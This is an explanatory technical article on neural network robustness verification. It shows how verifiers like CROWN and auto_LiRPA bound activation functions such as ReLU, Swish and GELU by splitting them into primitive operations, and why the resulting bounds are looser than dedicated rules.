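# Splitting activation functions into arithmetic operations for neural network verification, and what it costs in tightness

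## What does a verifier need to know about an activation function?

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The network alternates weighted sums with activation functions, which are fixed curves such as max(0, x) applied to each sum separately. Without these curves, each score would be a single weighted sum of the inputs. In neural network verification, a program called a verifier tries to prove statements about a network for every input in a region, rather than for a sample of test inputs.

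### The verification problem

A network that reads handwritten digits may correctly classify a 28-by-28-pixel image as a 7, yet misclassify it after changes to the pixels too faint for a person to notice. To rule this out, a verifier must prove that the network still predicts 7 for every image obtained by changing the brightness of each of the 784 pixels by at most ε, where ε is a fixed limit such as one hundredth of the brightness range. Testing might find a counterexample, but it cannot prove the claim, because even if each pixel could take only its two extreme values, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ images to try.

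Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, write the claim as a single inequality. Call the correct class c and the score of class i at the image x fᵢ(x). The worst-case margin is

h(x) = the smallest value of f_c(x) − fᵢ(x) over all classes i other than c,

and the network is robust at this image if h(x) > 0 throughout the region. So the question comes down to the minimum of h. Computing it exactly is an NP-complete problem, meaning that no known method handles all cases in reasonable time, and the difficulty appears early. Reluplex, an exact solver, can take several hours on a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons, according to Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. Verifiers that scale further settle for a number that provably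 lies at or below the minimum. If that number is positive, the proof is complete.

### From intervals to lines

The simplest way to get such a number is interval propagation, which computes an interval for every quantity in the network, layer by layer, from the intervals already computed. For example, suppose a toy network has two hidden neurons and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are both 0 in the original image. With ε = 1, each input lies in [−1, 1].

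z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 1 and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ + 1

a₁ = max(0, z₁) and a₂ = max(0, z₂)

h = a₁ − a₂ + 2.75

The function max(0, z) is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, and h serves as the margin. Both z₁ and z₂ lie in [−1, 3], so a₁ and a₂ lie in [0, 3], and h lies between 0 − 3 + 2.75 = −0.25 and 3 − 0 + 2.75 = 5.75. The proof fails because the lower bound is negative, even though the true range of h, [0.75, 4.75], is entirely positive. The lower bound pairs a₁ = 0 with a₂ = 3, but no input produces that pair, because a₂ reaches 3 only at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, where a₁ equals 1. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* that interval propagation extends easily to any network, but its bounds can be very loose.

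Linear bound propagation carries straight lines instead of bare intervals. For each hidden neuron it needs one line below the activation function and one above it, valid over the interval of that neuron's input. For ReLU on [−1, 3] a suitable pair is

z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ 0.75(z + 1).

To bound h from below, the verifier replaces a₁ by its lower line, because a₁ enters with a plus sign, and a₂ by its upper line, because a₂ enters with a minus sign. Then it substitutes the definitions of z₁ and z₂:

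h ≥ z₁ − 0.75(z₂ + 1) + 2.75

 = (x₁ + x₂ + 1) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂ + 2) + 2.75

 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 2.25.

A linear function on a box takes its minimum at a corner, here x₁ = x₂ = −1, which gives h ≥ 0.25. The margin is positive, so the property holds. The same steps with the lines exchanged give h ≤ −0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 3.25, and therefore h ≤ 5.25. The output interval [0.25, 5.25] is wider than the true range but narrower than the one from interval propagation, because x₁ stayed in the expression until the end and its effects on a₁ and a₂ mostly cancelled.

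This procedure is back-substitution, and a deeper network only repeats it. At each layer the verifier holds a linear expression in that layer's outputs. To bound from below, it replaces every output that has a positive coefficient by its lower line and every output that has a negative coefficient by its upper line, and collects terms. In the notation of Shi and colleagues the process ends with an expression A₀x + c in the inputs alone, whose minimum over the region around the original image x₀ is

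A₀x₀ − ε‖A₀‖₁ + c,

where ‖A₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. In the toy network this is 0 − 1 · (0.25 + 1.75) + 2.25 = 0.25, as before. The arithmetic is cheap: Zhang and colleagues, whose version of the method goes by the name CROWN, bounded networks of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Xu and colleagues later extended the procedure from plain stacks of layers to arbitrary computational graphs, in which steps may branch and rejoin, and proved that the final bound is valid whenever the rule for each individual step is valid.

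### What the two lines must satisfy

Back-substitution handles weighted sums exactly, so all the error comes from the nonlinear steps. For an activation function, the verifier needs only a way to compute, for any input interval [l, u], one line below the function and one above it over that interval. This pair of lines is called a linear relaxation of the function.

The lines must be sound, meaning that they bound the function at every point of the interval. A close fit is not enough. On [−1, 3], the line 0.7(z + 1) lies above ReLU over five sixths of the interval, but at z = 3 it gives 2.8 where ReLU gives 3. A verifier that used it as an upper line could declare a network robust based on an inequality that fails for some of the inputs being verified.

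Sound lines have been easy to find for ReLU because it consists of two straight pieces. Zhang and colleagues treat three cases. If l ≥ 0, ReLU is z, and if u ≤ 0, it is 0. In both cases, the upper and lower lines match ReLU exactly. If the interval straddles zero, the upper line is the chord between the end points, u(z − l)/(u − l), and the lower line can be any line az with slope a between 0 and 1. They choose a = 1 when u is at least as large as |l|, and a = 0 otherwise, because this minimizes the area between the lower line and the function.

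The choice matters more than it may seem to. In the toy network u = 3 and |l| = 1, so the rule gives a = 1, and the area between the two lines is 2. The slope a = 0 is equally sound but leaves an area of 6. With it the lower bound becomes

h ≥ 0 − 0.75(z₂ + 1) + 2.75 = −0.75x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 1.25 ≥ −0.25,

and the proof is lost. The output interval widens to [−0.25, 5.75], exactly what interval propagation gave.

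In a deeper network, looser lines in one layer can also loosen the bounds in later layers. To compute the interval [l, u] for a neuron in a later layer, the verifier treats that layer as if it were the output and runs the propagation on it, as Shi and colleagues describe. Suppose that h is the input to a third ReLU instead of the final margin. With the better lines, its interval is [0.25, 5.25], which is entirely positive, so this ReLU adds no error. With the worse lines, the interval is [−0.25, 5.75], which straddles zero, so the ReLU's upper and lower lines no longer coincide. The gap between them widens the intervals in the next layer, where the lines must then cover more of the curve, and so on to the output.

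Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the lower slope on trained networks. They compared their rule with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that differs only in keeping the lower line parallel to the upper one for each straddling neuron. They tested both methods on the same networks and the same 100 test images per network, skipping misclassified ones. With their rule, the largest perturbation they could certify grew by 19 to 21 per cent on a four-layer network for handwritten digits, and by 26 per cent on a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

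The envelope limits how tight a relaxation can be. It consists of the highest convex function that stays below the activation function on the interval and the lowest concave function that stays above it. No sound bounding line can enter the region between them. ReLU is convex, so on an interval that straddles zero it is its own lower envelope, and its upper envelope is the chord. Because the chord is already a straight line, bounding ReLU with one line on each side loses tightness only on the lower side, where a straight line must replace a bent boundary. On [−1, 3], the envelope encloses an area of 1.5, compared with 2 for the better pair of lines.

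Area is also the usual measure for comparing relaxations. As Paulsen and Wang (2022) explain in *LinSyn*, common practice is to minimize the area under the upper line and maximize the area under the lower line, one neuron at a time. Choosing the lines that make the network's final output intervals narrowest would be ideal, but that depends on every neuron at once and is impractical to compute. For functions of several inputs, volume replaces area. Shi and colleagues similarly integrate the gap between the two lines.

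The area rule is a heuristic, and it can select the wrong line. If the output of the toy network were a₁ alone, the rule would still select the lower line z₁, which gives a₁ ≥ −1. The line 0 leaves a larger area but gives the exact bound, a₁ ≥ 0. A smaller area usually tightens the final bound, but this is not guaranteed for a particular network and property.

### When the proof fails

A negative lower bound does not show whether a network is safe. If the constant in the toy network is 2.25 instead of 2.75, the true minimum of h is 0.25, so no allowed perturbation changes the class, but the better pair of lines gives only h ≥ −0.25. If the constant is 1.75, the bound is −0.75 and the true minimum is −0.25, so the network is vulnerable: the perturbation x₁ = 0, x₂ = −1 changes the class.

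A verifier that uses sound bounds never certifies a false property, but if the bounds are loose, it leaves true properties unproved. A user who then reads "not certified" as "not robust" will underestimate the network's robustness, which Paulsen and Wang call "a false sense of insecurity". A verifier can spend more time on branch-and-bound, which splits the intervals into parts and bounds each separately, but Shi and colleagues use it only after plain linear propagation has failed. How often propagation fails depends heavily on the lines used to bound the activation function.

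### Sigmoid, Swish and GELU

Curved activation functions need more care than ReLU. The sigmoid function,

sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

rises from 0 to 1 and is convex to the left of zero and concave to the right. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, has the same shape between −1 and 1. Zhang and colleagues exploit this. On an interval to the right of zero, the chord lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it; to the left, the roles are reversed. When the interval straddles zero, the upper line starts at the left end point and touches the curve somewhere to the right of zero, and the lower line starts at the right end point and touches the curve to the left of zero. The points of contact have no closed formula, but a binary search finds them. (If the point of contact would fall outside the interval, the chord serves instead.) Certifying networks with such curves took only about 20 per cent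 longer than certifying ReLU networks.

Swish, also known as SiLU, multiplies the sigmoid by its own input:

Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

GELU, the Gaussian error linear unit, does the same with the normal cumulative distribution function Φ:

GELU(x) = x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) = ½(1 + erf(x/√2))

and erf is the error function, an integral that has no elementary formula. Programmers often replace it by an approximation that uses tanh, as *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) notes:

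GELU(x) ≈ 0.5x(1 + tanh[√(2/π)(x + 0.044715x³)]).

Google's Gemma 3, for example, uses the approximate form, according to *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025). The two formulas give nearly equal values but are different functions, so a proof about one is not strictly a proof about the other.

Both Swish and GELU look like a ReLU with a rounded corner, except that they dip below zero for negative inputs, Swish to about −0.28 and GELU to about −0.17. They are convex in the middle and concave towards both ends, with the curvature changing sign near ±2.4 for Swish and at ±√2 for GELU. The method for sigmoid relies on a single sign change at zero, so it cannot be used unchanged.

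These functions are common in language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) lists the activation functions of 18 widely used models, including Llama-3, Qwen-3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-1, and all are from the Swish or GELU family. Many of the models use a gated form, SwiGLU, which multiplies the Swish of one weighted sum by a second weighted sum. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated unit in modern language models. Gemma has used the GELU counterpart, GeGLU, according to *Geometric Monomial (GEM)* (2026). One exception is the Nemotron-3 architecture, which squares the output of ReLU, according to *Training nGPT* (2026). These language models are far larger than the networks in the experiments above, but smaller networks use the same functions, and Shi and colleagues include GELU networks in their tests.

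Nor is the list of functions closed. The language model Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses a gate named SiTU, for which *GC-MoE K3* (2026) gives the formula

[4 tanh(g/4) · sigmoid(g)] · [25 tanh(u/25)],

where g and u are two weighted sums. For small g, 4 tanh(g/4) is close to g, and the first bracket is almost Swish. For large g it levels off. At g = 8, Swish is about 8.0 and the first bracket about 3.9, so a tight lower line for Swish on an interval that reaches that far would not be sound for SiTU.

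## How can a verifier bound a function it has no rule for?

SiTU, the gate in Kimi K3, is so new that a verifier is unlikely to have a pair of bounding lines for it. An expert can derive them by hand, but this is slow. Paulsen and Wang point out that hand-made bounds for sigmoid and tanh, or for the gates of recurrent networks, were each enough for a publication. Hand-made bounds also take a lot of code. In *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) count 1,340 lines of code in the verifier α-CROWN for the one-variable functions that their own method also supports.

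A verifier with no rule for a function can instead decompose it into a sequence of primitive operations. A primitive operation is one for which the verifier has a built-in bounding rule. SiTU, for example, consists of two tanh curves, a sigmoid and some multiplications, and a verifier may well have a rule for each of these even if it has none for SiTU. It can then bound the pieces one at a time and combine the results.

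### The function as a graph

The rewritten function is a computational graph, a set of elementary steps that each use only inputs, constants and the results of earlier steps. In a diagram, each step is a node, and arrows show where its result is used. The arrows never form a loop. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the example ReLU(2x − 1) + 3, which takes four steps: multiply by 2, subtract 1, apply ReLU, and add 3.

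Swish takes five:

v₁ = −x

v₂ = exp(v₁)

v₃ = 1 + v₂

v₄ = 1/v₃

v₅ = x · v₄

The fourth result is sigmoid(x) and the fifth is Swish(x). Arrows run from x to both v₁ and v₅. If the verifier has a rule for sigmoid, the first four steps become a single sigmoid step, followed by the multiplication.

GELU in its tanh form is longer:

w₁ = x²

w₂ = x · w₁

w₃ = 0.044715 · w₂

w₄ = x + w₃

w₅ = √(2/π) · w₄

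w₆ = tanh(w₅)

w₇ = 1 + w₆

w₈ = 0.5 · x

w₉ = w₈ · w₇

Arrows run from x to w₁, w₂, w₄ and w₈. Only four of the nine steps are nonlinear: the square, the tanh and the two products w₂ and w₉. The exact form of GELU has a shorter graph (divide by √2, apply erf, add 1, halve, multiply by x), but it requires a rule for erf.

### A rule for each kind of step

Addition, subtraction and multiplication by a constant only form weighted sums, so they need no approximation.

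The product of two varying quantities is not linear. Suppose that x lies in [x_low, x_up] and y in [y_low, y_up]. Then neither x − x_low nor y − y_low can be negative, so

(x − x_low)(y − y_low) ≥ 0.

Multiplying this out and leaving only xy on the left gives

xy ≥ x_low·y + y_low·x − x_low·y_low.

The right-hand side is a plane that stays below the product everywhere on the box. Three more pairs of nonnegative factors give three more planes:

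(x_up − x)(y_up − y) ≥ 0 gives xy ≥ x_up·y + y_up·x − x_up·y_up

(x_up − x)(y − y_low) ≥ 0 gives xy ≤ x_up·y + y_low·x − x_up·y_low

(x − x_low)(y_up − y) ≥ 0 gives xy ≤ x_low·y + y_up·x − x_low·y_up

These two lower and two upper planes are the McCormick planes. The gap between each plane and the true product is exactly the expression on the left of the plane's inequality. For the lower plane derived first, the gap is zero along the edges x = x_low and y = y_low, and it grows to (x_up − x_low)(y_up − y_low) at the opposite corner. Halving both intervals therefore cuts the largest gap to a quarter.

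Back-substitution can use only one plane on each side, and the volume criterion does not favor either lower plane, because the volume between the plane and the product is the same for both. Shi and colleagues take a weighted average of the two, with a weight α between 0 and 1. Because both planes are lower bounds, their average is one too for any such α, so the verifier can tune α to improve the final bound on the network instead of the fit at this one multiplication. They combine the upper planes in the same way.

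For functions of one variable, the usual lines are a chord and a tangent. The exponential is convex, so every chord lies above it and every tangent below it. The tangent at a point d gives

exp(t) ≥ exp(d) · (1 + t − d).

For concave functions such as the logarithm and the square root, the verifier uses the chord as the lower bound and the tangent as the upper bound. For tanh and sigmoid, which change curvature at zero, it uses the lines that Zhang and colleagues worked out.

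Division then needs no two-variable rule of its own, because x/y is x times 1/y. If y lies in [l, u] with l > 0, the reciprocal is convex, and the tangent at d and the chord give

2/d − y/d² ≤ 1/y ≤ 1/l + 1/u − y/(l·u).

If the whole interval is negative, the reciprocal is concave and the two lines swap roles. The McCormick planes handle the remaining multiplication.

### Swish on the interval [−1.5, 5.5]

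Paulsen and Wang work through this case for auto_LiRPA, the library that Xu and colleagues released with their method. They print coefficients with two or three decimals, and the rounding makes both of their final lines fail to bound Swish at x = −1.5, by about 0.004. The same calculation is sound if it starts from three decimals and rounds each starting value in the safe direction.

Write s for sigmoid(x). The chord and a tangent from the left end point give

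0.116x + 0.356 ≤ s ≤ 0.221x + 0.514,

and s lies in [0.182, 0.996]. The lower plane built from x_low = −1.5 and s_low = 0.182 is

x·s ≥ −1.5s + 0.182x + 0.273.

Because s has a negative coefficient, the verifier replaces it by its upper line:

x·s ≥ −1.5(0.221x + 0.514) + 0.182x + 0.273 = −0.1495x − 0.498.

For the other side it uses the upper plane built from x_low = −1.5 and s_up = 0.996, and replaces s by its lower line:

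x·s ≤ −1.5(0.116x + 0.356) + 0.996x + 1.494 = 0.822x + 0.96.

The upper line comes within 0.004 of Swish at both ends of the interval, but the lower line falls as x grows, even though Swish rises over most of the interval. At x = 5.5, the lower line is at −1.32, while Swish is about 5.48. This gap comes mainly from the multiplication rule, which allows for pairs of x and s that no single input produces.

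The other lower plane gives 1.634x − 3.52, which is nearly exact at the right end but drops to −5.97 at the left. Shi and colleagues' weighting, with 0.937 on the plane used first, gives an almost level line that stays above −0.64. That is still well below Swish's true minimum of about −0.28, but it halves the worst value of the original line.

### Why the combined bound is sound

The argument is an induction over the graph, with the steps numbered so that each uses only earlier results. The claim is that, for every step, the verifier has an interval and a lower and an upper linear function of the network's inputs, all valid throughout the input region.

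For the inputs the claim is immediate, because each input is its own lower and upper bound and the region gives its interval. Now suppose the claim holds for all steps before some step v = f(a, b). At any point of the region, a and b lie in their intervals, so the rule for f applies and gives an inequality of the form

v ≥ p·a + q·b + r.

The verifier then replaces a and b by their lower or upper lines according to the signs of p and q, as in back-substitution, which cannot increase the right-hand side. The result is a linear function of the inputs that lies below v, and its minimum over the region is a valid lower end for the interval of v. Upper bounds work the same way. The claim therefore holds at each step up to and including the output.

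Xu and colleagues call this procedure forward mode because the lines travel from the inputs to the output. Their backward mode is back-substitution on a graph, where every replacement likewise keeps the inequality true. The only complication is a result with several arrows leaving it, such as x in Swish. The algorithm counts those arrows so that it can add up the coefficients from every node that uses the result before processing the result itself. In the example, x receives −0.3315 through the sigmoid and 0.182 directly from the product, for a total of −0.1495.

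This proof doesn't depend on how tight the rules are, so a developer can replace any rule with a tighter one without changing the rest of the program. But every rule must hold for all combinations of values in its input intervals, including combinations that never occur. Rounding a sigmoid line the wrong way in the third decimal place is enough to make the bound on Swish false, and the error carries into every later step.

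### Arithmetic alone is not enough

Paulsen and Wang attribute auto_LiRPA's ability to split GELU to its support for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, but these four operations alone are not enough. Starting from x and constants, they can produce only rational functions, which are ratios of two polynomials. If a rational function approaches a finite limit as x goes to minus infinity, it approaches the same limit as x goes to plus infinity. Sigmoid instead approaches 0 and 1, tanh and erf approach −1 and 1, and exp approaches 0 on the left but grows without limit on the right. No finite combination of the four operations can therefore reproduce any of these functions exactly. Paulsen and Wang's own example uses a rule for sigmoid as well as one for multiplication.

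A verifier can split Swish or GELU only if its primitives include exp, sigmoid, tanh or erf. Other functions in Kern and colleagues' collection require additional primitives. Mish, which is x · tanh(ln(1 + eˣ)), needs a logarithm, and arctan(x)² − x needs the arctangent.

A verifier that really has nothing but arithmetic can replace the missing function by a polynomial, provided that someone has proved how large the error can be. If a polynomial p differs from exp by at most δ on an interval, then

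p(t) − δ ≤ exp(t) ≤ p(t) + δ

there, and the verifier can bound p by arithmetic and widen the result by δ. For example, take the fourth-degree Taylor polynomial

p(t) = 1 + t + t²/2 + t³/6 + t⁴/24

on [−1, 1]. The standard remainder formula gives an error of at most e/120, or about 0.023. Leaving out this margin would be a mistake even though the polynomial looks accurate: at t = −1 it equals 0.375, while exp(−1) is 0.368, so p is not a lower bound. Nor does the margin carry over to other intervals. At t = −5 the polynomial gives 13.7 and the exponential 0.007.

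This warning applies to TorchLean, a library for neural networks in the proof language Lean, which contains low-order Taylor approximations of exp, log, tanh and sigmoid. Its documentation, in *NN.MLTheory.CROWN.Operators.Activations*, describes them as "executable approximations, not theorem-backed enclosures" and excludes bounds derived from them from the part of the library whose soundness holds without further assumptions. For proofs, it recommends using validated interval arithmetic or staying with the operations that the library's main soundness theorem covers.

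### From factorable functions to auto_LiRPA

The idea is much older than neural network verification. In 1976 the mathematician Garth McCormick was looking for a way to find the global minimum of a function that may have many local ones. He called a function factorable if it can be built from its variables in finitely many steps, each of which adds or multiplies two earlier results or applies a function of one variable to one earlier result. Swish and GELU are both factorable. McCormick showed how to build a convex function below any factorable function, and a concave one above it, by working through the steps in order. These bounds can be curved, and minimizing a curved one takes an optimization routine. Linear bound propagation avoids this by using only linear bounds.

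Before 2020, researchers extended linear bound propagation to each new kind of network separately. Xu and colleagues mention separate implementations for residual, graph convolutional and recurrent networks and for Transformers, and compare this to the time before automatic differentiation, when programmers derived gradients by hand. Their library, auto_LiRPA, instead takes an ordinary PyTorch model and applies a rule at each node of its computational graph.

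A short table in their paper sorts the rules into three types of operation. Affine transformations (weighted sums plus constants) cover dense and convolutional layers. Nonlinear functions of one input cover the activation functions. Nonlinear functions of two inputs cover multiplication and division, and a product of two varying matrices breaks down into multiplications followed by sums. The table gives the formulas that pass the coefficients through the node, which are the same for every function of a given type. So to add a one-input function, a developer only has to supply the slopes and offsets of its two lines.

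Each nonlinear node also needs an interval for its input. Xu and colleagues say that running back-substitution separately for every node takes a great deal of computation, so they offer faster combinations, such as interval propagation for the intermediate nodes and back-substitution for the output only. Decomposition increases the computation by adding nonlinear nodes. Swish written with exp, for example, has three, where a dedicated rule would have one. Kern and colleagues list both computing time and loose bounds as drawbacks of decomposition.

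Xu and colleagues built the library for complicated network structures. Paulsen and Wang note that it was not designed for complicated activation functions, though in 2022 it was the only tool they knew of that could handle them.

### What the tools support now

The verifier α,β-CROWN uses auto_LiRPA as its core and adds branch-and-bound. It won the competition for neural network verifiers every year from 2021 to 2025, according to Verified-Intelligence's *auto_LiRPA* (2020), the library's public code repository.

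GELU now has a dedicated rule. The repository's news list records adjustable bounds for sine, cosine and GELU in September 2023, and Shi and colleagues give the details for GELU. If the input interval contains zero in its interior, the upper line is the chord and the lower line is a tangent. The verifier can move the tangent point within a range it finds by binary search. If the interval lies on one side of zero, they adapt the method for sigmoid. Older comparisons may predate this rule. For example, the version of auto_LiRPA that Paulsen and Wang tested in 2022 still had to split GELU.

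The news list, which runs to December 2025, includes no such rule for Swish. The list may not name every operator, but the library most likely still treats Swish as sigmoid followed by a multiplication. Both steps have improved since 2020. Adjustable lines for sigmoid and tanh were added in 2021, and the weighted McCormick planes for multiplication came with the work on GELU.

A user who wants better bounds than the split gives can add a dedicated rule. Following auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators* instructions, the user writes a PyTorch function with a name that the library can recognize, a module that calls it, a class that computes its bounds, and an entry that links the name to the class. The instructions include no check that the bounds are sound, so the user has to ensure this. Because the library matches rules to functions by name, a dedicated rule presumably helps only if the model calls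 the function under that name. If a programmer types out the tanh formula for GELU, the result is the nine-step graph, which the library would split even though it has a rule for GELU.

Decomposition also works on expressions much larger than an activation function, which nobody is likely to bound as a whole by hand. Li and colleagues use it for control systems, where the expression to verify combines a neural controller, the physics of the machine and a function that measures distance from a stable state. Shi and colleagues verify a network that proposes operating plans for electric power plants. Their graph contains the network and the equations for power generation and balance, and includes sines, squares and products. One of the 23 properties in this benchmark is false. The verifier proves the other 22 with branch-and-bound and 16 of them without it.

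### Where decomposition fails

Sometimes the trouble is a missing primitive. The maximum of two quantities is a simple operation, yet arithmetic cannot express it. ReLU, for example, is zero on half of the number line, and a rational function with infinitely many zeros is zero everywhere. A verifier that has ReLU can get around this with

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b),

and one that has the absolute value can use (a + b + |a − b|)/2. Without either, it needs a separate rule. TorchLean's *NN.MLTheory.CROWN.Operators.Arithmetic* lists minimum, maximum and absolute value among its primitives, alongside the reciprocal, the square root and powers.

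Piecewise definitions cause a similar difficulty. The activation function ELU equals x for positive x and eˣ − 1 otherwise, and "otherwise" is not an arithmetic operation. If the input interval lies on one side of zero, the verifier can keep the piece that applies. If not, it needs a single formula for both, which in this case exists:

ELU(x) = ReLU(x) + exp(−ReLU(−x)) − 1.

A function with a jump has no such formula, because sums, products and compositions of continuous functions are continuous. The quotient x/|x| gives the sign of x, but it is undefined at zero, where the jump is.

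No linear upper bound exists for 1/y on an interval that contains zero and positive numbers, because 1/y exceeds every line as y approaches zero from above. A verifier can only report failure or return an infinite bound. This is the right answer if the true denominator reaches zero, but the zero may result from loose intermediate bounds. For example, the denominator of x/(1 + x·x) is never less than 1, but on [−2, 2] a verifier that treats x·x as a product of two unrelated factors computes [−4, 4] for the product and [−3, 5] for the denominator. A rule for squares gives [0, 4] and [1, 5], so the verifier can bound the division. Splitting the input interval at zero also works, because the product rule then gives [0, 4] for x·x on each half.

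Swish written with exp can run into the same trouble. Its denominator, 1 + exp(−x), always exceeds 1, but the verifier's lower bound on it can be negative. Suppose x lies in [−8, 12], so t = −x lies in [−12, 8], and the verifier bounds exp(t) from below by the tangent at the midpoint, t = −2. At t = −12 the tangent is −1.22, so the lower bound on the denominator is −0.22. The verifier can avoid this by intersecting the interval from the lines with the one from interval propagation, which never drops below zero for an exponential. Or it can place the tangent point less than 1 above the left end of t's interval. By the tangent formula, the line then stays positive on the whole interval.

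Finally, the exponential can exceed the range of the computer's numbers. The largest number in single precision is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which exp(t) passes at t = 88.7. In half precision the limit is 65,504, which exp(t) passes at t = 11.1. Loose intervals in a deep network can reach such values even if the network never does. The overflow does little harm when a program evaluates Swish at one point. For x = −100, it computes 1/(1 + ∞) = 0 and returns 0, almost exactly the right value. But when a verifier bounds the exponential, the chord gets an infinite slope, and later steps may subtract infinity from infinity or multiply it by zero, which gives NaN ("not a number"). Every ordering comparison with NaN counts as false. A verifier that certifies a network only if the bound is greater than zero will then not certify it, which is safe, but one that rejects a network only if the bound is at most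 zero will certify it without a valid bound. A primitive rule for sigmoid avoids the problem, since for negative x a program can compute sigmoid as eˣ/(1 + eˣ), in which no exponential exceeds 1.

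## Why is the combined bound looser than a bound on the whole function?

The combined bound is loose because every rule also covers combinations of values that no single input can produce. One subtraction is enough to show the effect. If x lies in [0, 1], then x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives

[0, 1] − [0, 1] = [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1].

### The dependency problem

The interval [−1, 1] is the exact range of x₁ − x₂ when x₁ and x₂ are separate variables in [0, 1]. The subtraction rule uses only the two intervals, which don't show that they belong to the same variable. This is an example of the dependency problem, in which the calculation lets each occurrence of a variable vary independently, although all occurrences have the same value. *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020) points out that for x −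 x on an interval [a, b], the computed interval is twice as wide as [a, b], while the true range is a single point.

A looser bound can make a proof fail. *Verified Real Number Calculations* (2007) considers the expression 2x − x for x in [0, 1], which cannot be negative. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2], which doesn't prove this. Simplifying the expression to x first gives [0, 1], which completes the proof. Without simplification, the computed lower bound on a piece [a, b] is 2a − b, so splitting [0, 1] into ten equal pieces raises the overall lower bound from −1 to −0.1, but no finite number of pieces raises it to 0.

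The bound becomes loose when the operations are combined. Kearfott, in *Interval Computations*, notes that adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing intervals gives exactly the range of the corresponding operation on numbers. But for x(x − 1) on [0, 1], the factors lie in [0, 1] and [−1, 0], so the product rule gives [−1, 0], while the true range is [−1/4, 0]. To reach −1, the first x would have to be 1 and the second 0 at the same time.

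In 1966 the mathematician Ramon Moore proved that interval arithmetic without rounding gives the exact range of a function on a box if the function is continuous there and its formula is a single-use expression, meaning that each variable appears at most once. Rounding aside, interval arithmetic can therefore overestimate the range of a continuous function only when its formula repeats a variable. *Moore's Single-Use-Expression Theorem on Extended Real Intervals* (Walster, 2001) gives Moore's conditions for rational expressions without division by zero. The version with continuity also covers exp, tanh and the other one-variable primitives.

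The proof goes through the formula step by step. Suppose the intervals for two intermediate results a and b are exact, and take any value in the interval computed for a + b. That value is the sum of some value of a and some value of b, each produced by some inputs. If a and b share no variables, these inputs can be combined into one point of the box, where a + b takes that value. In x − x, with x in [0, 1], the inputs that give −1 can't be combined, because the first x must be 0 and the second must be 1.

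Even when x appears only once, the combined bound can be loose if one of the operations is discontinuous. *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* gives the example (1/x)² on [−1, 1], whose true range starts at 1. The reciprocal takes values up to −1 and from 1 upwards, but none in between. The smallest interval containing both parts is the whole number line, and squaring it gives a lower bound of 0.

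The theorem does not cover Swish in its usual form, x · sigmoid(x), because x appears twice. Some functions have no formula that uses x only once. *Using Gradual Numbers to Analyze Non-Monotonic Functions of Fuzzy Intervals* (2007) gives x·eˣ as an example, and Swish is probably another because its form is very similar.

Linear bound propagation removes part of the problem because it keeps x as a symbol. In x − x, the coefficients 1 and −1 add up to 0, so the bound is exact. In the toy network, the effects of x₁ on the two hidden neurons mostly cancelled in the same way. But this works only for sums. At a multiplication, the verifier must first replace the product with a plane, which loses some tightness.

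### A curve inside a box

In the earlier Swish example on [−1.5, 5.5], the factor x lies in [−1.5, 5.5] and the factor s = sigmoid(x) lies in about [0.182, 0.996]. These intervals form a box. The pairs (x, s) that actually occur form a curve from the box's lower left corner to its upper right corner, because the sigmoid function is increasing.

The McCormick planes have to bound the product x·s at every point of the box, including the upper left corner, where x = −1.5, s = 0.996 and the product is −1.49. The curve never comes near that corner, since the sigmoid of −1.5 is 0.182. Interval arithmetic still returns −1.49 as the minimum of Swish on this interval, but the true minimum is −0.28, near x = −1.28.

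We call the gap between a plane and the product, measured at a point on the curve, the box loss. It is the form the dependency problem takes in linear bounds. A better multiplication rule would not remove it, because the two lower planes together already form the lower envelope of the product over the box, which is the highest convex lower bound that is valid for independent factors. To get a tighter bound, a verifier has to use the factors' shared dependence on x.

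### Functions inside functions

Splitting also loses tightness in formulas that use x only once, such as sigmoid written as 1/(1 + exp(−x)). By the theorem, interval arithmetic gives the exact range on [−2, 2], which is 0.119 to 0.881. But the exact range doesn't show how closely a bound follows the curve between the end points.

At x = 0 the true value is 0.5. To bound it from below, the verifier first needs an upper bound on exp(−x), because a larger exponential makes the quotient smaller. The best concave upper bound is the chord, which at x = 0 has the height

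(7.389 + 0.135)/2 = 3.762,

whereas exp(0) is 1. The lower bound on the quotient is therefore 1/(1 + 3.762) = 0.210. The upper bound, from the chord of the reciprocal, comes out at 0.790. The envelope of sigmoid on the same interval runs from 0.473 to 0.527 at this point, so the combined bound is more than ten times as wide.

The combined bound is loose even though each piece here has the tightest possible convex and concave bounds. At x = 0, the exponential step only guarantees that the exponential lies between 1 and 3.762. The reciprocal's bounds must then hold over that whole range, although only the value 1 occurs. We call this second kind of gap the nesting loss. It disappears at the two ends of the interval, where the chord meets the exponential and the range shrinks to a point, so the combined bound is exact there.

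These figures use curved bounds, as in McCormick's original method. Wilhelm, Wang and Stuber (2022) state in *Convex and Concave Envelopes of Artificial Neural Network Activation Functions* that the lower bound for such a composition is the convex lower bound of the outer function, evaluated at whichever value between the inner bounds makes it smallest. A verifier that uses the same steps but only straight lines cannot get a tighter bound than 0.210 at x = 0, though it can match that figure if it draws the tangent to the reciprocal at the right point.

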